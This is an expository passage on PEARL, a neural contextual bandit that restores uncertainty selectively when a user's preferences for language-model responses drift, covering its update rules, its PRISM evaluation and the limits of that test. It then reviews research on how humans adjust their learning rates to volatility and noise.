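In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) propose a more selective way to forget. Their system chooses one of several responses for a user, receives the user's rating for only that response, and learns from the rating. Researchers call this a contextual bandit problem. The system must balance choosing the response it predicts the user will like best against trying others that might be better.

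A small neural network turns each combination of user and response into a list of 128 features, g, and predicts a rating between 0 and 1. The system also calculates how uncertain the prediction is:

σ = √(gᵀA⁻¹g), where A = λI + Σ ggᵀ

The sum runs over the responses the system has already tried, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the initial uncertainty. Each new observation adds to A and reduces σ for similar responses. In a standard neural bandit, this confidence only grows, so the system may stop exploring the responses for which a user's preference has changed.

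PEARL also tracks a running average of its prediction errors for each user, e, and repeats these steps:

1. Predict a rating for every available response and calculate its σ.
2. Choose the response with the highest value of predicted rating + 4 · e · σ. The second term is a bonus for exploring.
3. Observe the rating and reduce uncertainty along the chosen response's features, as a standard neural bandit does.
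4. If the error is larger than e, and e is above 0.05, add 0.01 · error² · ggᵀ to A⁻¹. This restores uncertainty along the same features, up to the level the system started with.
5. Set e to 0.3 times its old value plus 0.7 times the new error.
6. After every 1,000 interactions, retrain the network on recent ratings, using at most the latest 2,000, and recalculate A⁻¹.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy illustrate the idea with a user whose preference for verbosity flips while their preference for formality stays the same. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each preference has one feature, the system has seen 99 responses along each, and λ = 1. Both uncertainties are then 0.10. The running error is also 0.10. The system chooses a verbose response, predicts a rating of 0.9 and gets 0.2, an error of 0.7.

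| | σ for verbosity | σ for formality | Running error e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surprise | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After one error of 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| After many such errors without retraining | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

By the last row, the system's uncertainty about verbosity is what it would be after only 13 verbose responses, but its uncertainty about formality has not increased. Discounting would have raised both. The increase is less selective at first, because the running error multiplies the bonus for all of this user's responses. After the first surprise, the bonus rises from 0.04 to 0.25 for verbosity and from 0.04 to 0.21 for formality.

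Real responses also mix features. If the disappointing response had been both verbose and formal, PEARL would have restored uncertainty about both, since one rating can't show which feature was responsible. The system would then have to try responses that differ in only one of those features.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove that if preferences change along s of d feature directions, uniform discounting, which raises uncertainty in every direction, adds about d/s times as much total uncertainty as an equal increase in only the s directions that changed. With 5 of 128 directions, the ratio is about 26. The result assumes that all directions start out about equally uncertain, and it measures added uncertainty rather than the quality of the chosen responses.

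Step 4 affects which responses the system tries, but the network's predictions don't change until the later retraining. Nothing in that retraining protects old weights, so learning a new preference could still cause catastrophic forgetting in PEARL unless rehearsal or another protective method were added.

### The test on PRISM

The main test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy kept 5,011 interactions in which a person had rated four responses and the ratings differed substantially. They trained the network on half of each user's data, then simulated drift by inverting all the ratings from some users, so that a rating of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 became 0.15.

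The table shows the average rating of the chosen responses after ten passes through the data. The greedy system always chose the response with the highest predicted rating but kept learning.

| Users with inverted ratings | PEARL | PEARL without step 4 | Greedy | Never updated | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | – | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
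| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

With half the users inverted, PEARL beat greedy selection by 4.0 points on a 100-point scale. It beat PEARL without step 4, the best neural bandit in the main comparison, by 2.5 points. The model that never updated did no better than random choice with 50% of users inverted, and clearly worse than random with 75% inverted.

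Uniform forgetting did badly when half the users were inverted. The best sliding window scored 0.560. Discounting the neural bandit's confidence by 1% at each step scored 0.581, and discounting it by 0.1% scored 0.614, about the same as no discounting. A system that reset all its uncertainty when errors became large scored 0.621, which reduces PEARL's lead to 2 points. Restoring uncertainty after every rating, however small the error, scored 0.637, so waiting for unusually large errors added little.

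PEARL's advantage also depended on repeated passes through the same data. After one pass, it was 1.3 points behind greedy selection with 25% of users inverted, had no significant lead with 50%, and was already 4.7 points ahead with 75%. In another test, where preferences drifted over three passes and then settled, PEARL finished 3.6 points ahead of greedy selection but only 0.2 ahead of the version without step 4.

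The simulated drift reversed all of an affected user's preferences. It therefore didn't cover the case that motivated the method, in which a user changes their mind about verbosity but still prefers formality. The test shows that PEARL can recover when some users change completely, but it doesn't show whether PEARL preserves the preferences a user hasn't changed.

Continued learning also kept the predictions calibrated. The average gap between predicted and observed ratings was about 0.01 for PEARL and only slightly larger for greedy selection. For the model that never updated, the gap was 0.37 when half the users were inverted and 0.42 when 75% were. Ordinary updates therefore seem to account for most of the improvement in calibration.

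PEARL's network has only about 100,000 parameters and chooses among responses from frozen language models. Larger reward models might need a more efficient way to limit the restored uncertainty, because the current method's computation grows with the cube of the number of features. With 4,096 features instead of 128, the method would need about 33,000 times as much computation.

The method also depends on honest and reasonably careful feedback, because a false rating produces the same error as a real change of taste, and PEARL cannot distinguish them. Steady noise can also trigger step 4, because some errors will always be larger than their recent average. In the tests, the step took effect in about 40% of interactions.

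### How quickly should a brain revise its values?

A brain that learns by moving an estimate part of the way toward each new outcome has the same problem. The fraction it moves, its learning rate α, should be high when values are volatile, meaning that they change often, and low when outcomes are noisy. If a value drifts randomly with variance v per step, and each observation of it has noise with variance s, the best long-run learning rate is

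α = [√(q² + 4q) − q] / 2, where q = v/s

The best rate is 0.10 for q = 0.01, 0.27 for q = 0.1 and 0.62 for q = 1. It stays the same if values become ten times as volatile and outcomes ten times as noisy. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* (Piray and Daw, 2021) argues that learners must estimate volatility and noise together, whereas much of the earlier research considered only one of them.

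Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, tested whether people adjust their learning rates to volatility. Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle. In the stable phase, blue was correct 75% of the time for 120 trials. In the volatile phase, the odds switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants did the volatile phase first.

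People had higher learning rates in the volatile phase. An ideal statistical learner predicted their choices better than models with learning rates fitted to those choices, even though its own learning rate was not fitted to them. In a second experiment, brain scans showed that activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain's midline, rose and fell with estimated volatility when people saw each outcome. People with a stronger volatility signal there also tended to have higher learning rates. In both experiments, people learned new values within a few hundred trials, so the results don't show how volatility affects values held for years.

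Later work supports the basic result. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* reports that people's learning rates adapted to volatility. In *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, people played slot machines in two simulated casinos, one stable and one volatile. They used a higher learning rate in the volatile casino even when the casinos alternated at random from trial to trial. People can therefore revise values quickly in one context without doing so everywhere. *Inducing Affective Learning Biases with Cognitive Training and Prefrontal tDCS* describes evidence that healthy adults can also separately adjust their learning rates for good and bad events.

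Other experiments have found lower learning rates in volatile environments. In *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* (Lloyd, McKay and Furl, 2025), 181 adolescents and adults collected apples from trees that gradually ran out. Simulations showed that a higher learning rate would work better when the orchard was volatile, but people used a lower one. They adapted by changing how randomly they chose between staying at a tree and leaving. *Fruit bats adjust their decision-making process according to environmental dynamics* reports average learning rates of 0.22 in a stable environment and 0.14 in a volatile one, although individual rates varied widely. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* calls the experimental evidence "equivocal".

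People may also mistake noise for change. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, give the example of a slow drive to work. A driver delayed by a broken-down lorry has no reason to take another route tomorrow, but one delayed by long-lasting roadworks does. Pulcu and Browning varied volatility and noise independently while 70 people learned how much money they would win or lose from each of two shapes. Both kinds of uncertainty produced similar ranges of outcomes, so participants had to tell them apart by the order of the outcomes.

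Participants raised their learning rates when volatility increased, but they didn't consistently lower them when noise increased. When volatility was low, more noise even raised their learning rates. Pulcu and Browning reproduced the overall pattern with a statistical learner that had only a coarse estimate of noise and often misclassified noise as volatility. They had fitted this learner to each person's choices, so predicting those choices well is only weak evidence that people learn this way. However, its estimates also helped explain changes in participants' pupil size, which the researchers had not used to fit it.

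*Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* describes a simulation of an extreme form of the same mistake. A learner that couldn't represent noise at all treated it as volatility, and learned faster as outcomes became noisier. Such a learner would abandon an accurate value after a few unlucky outcomes.
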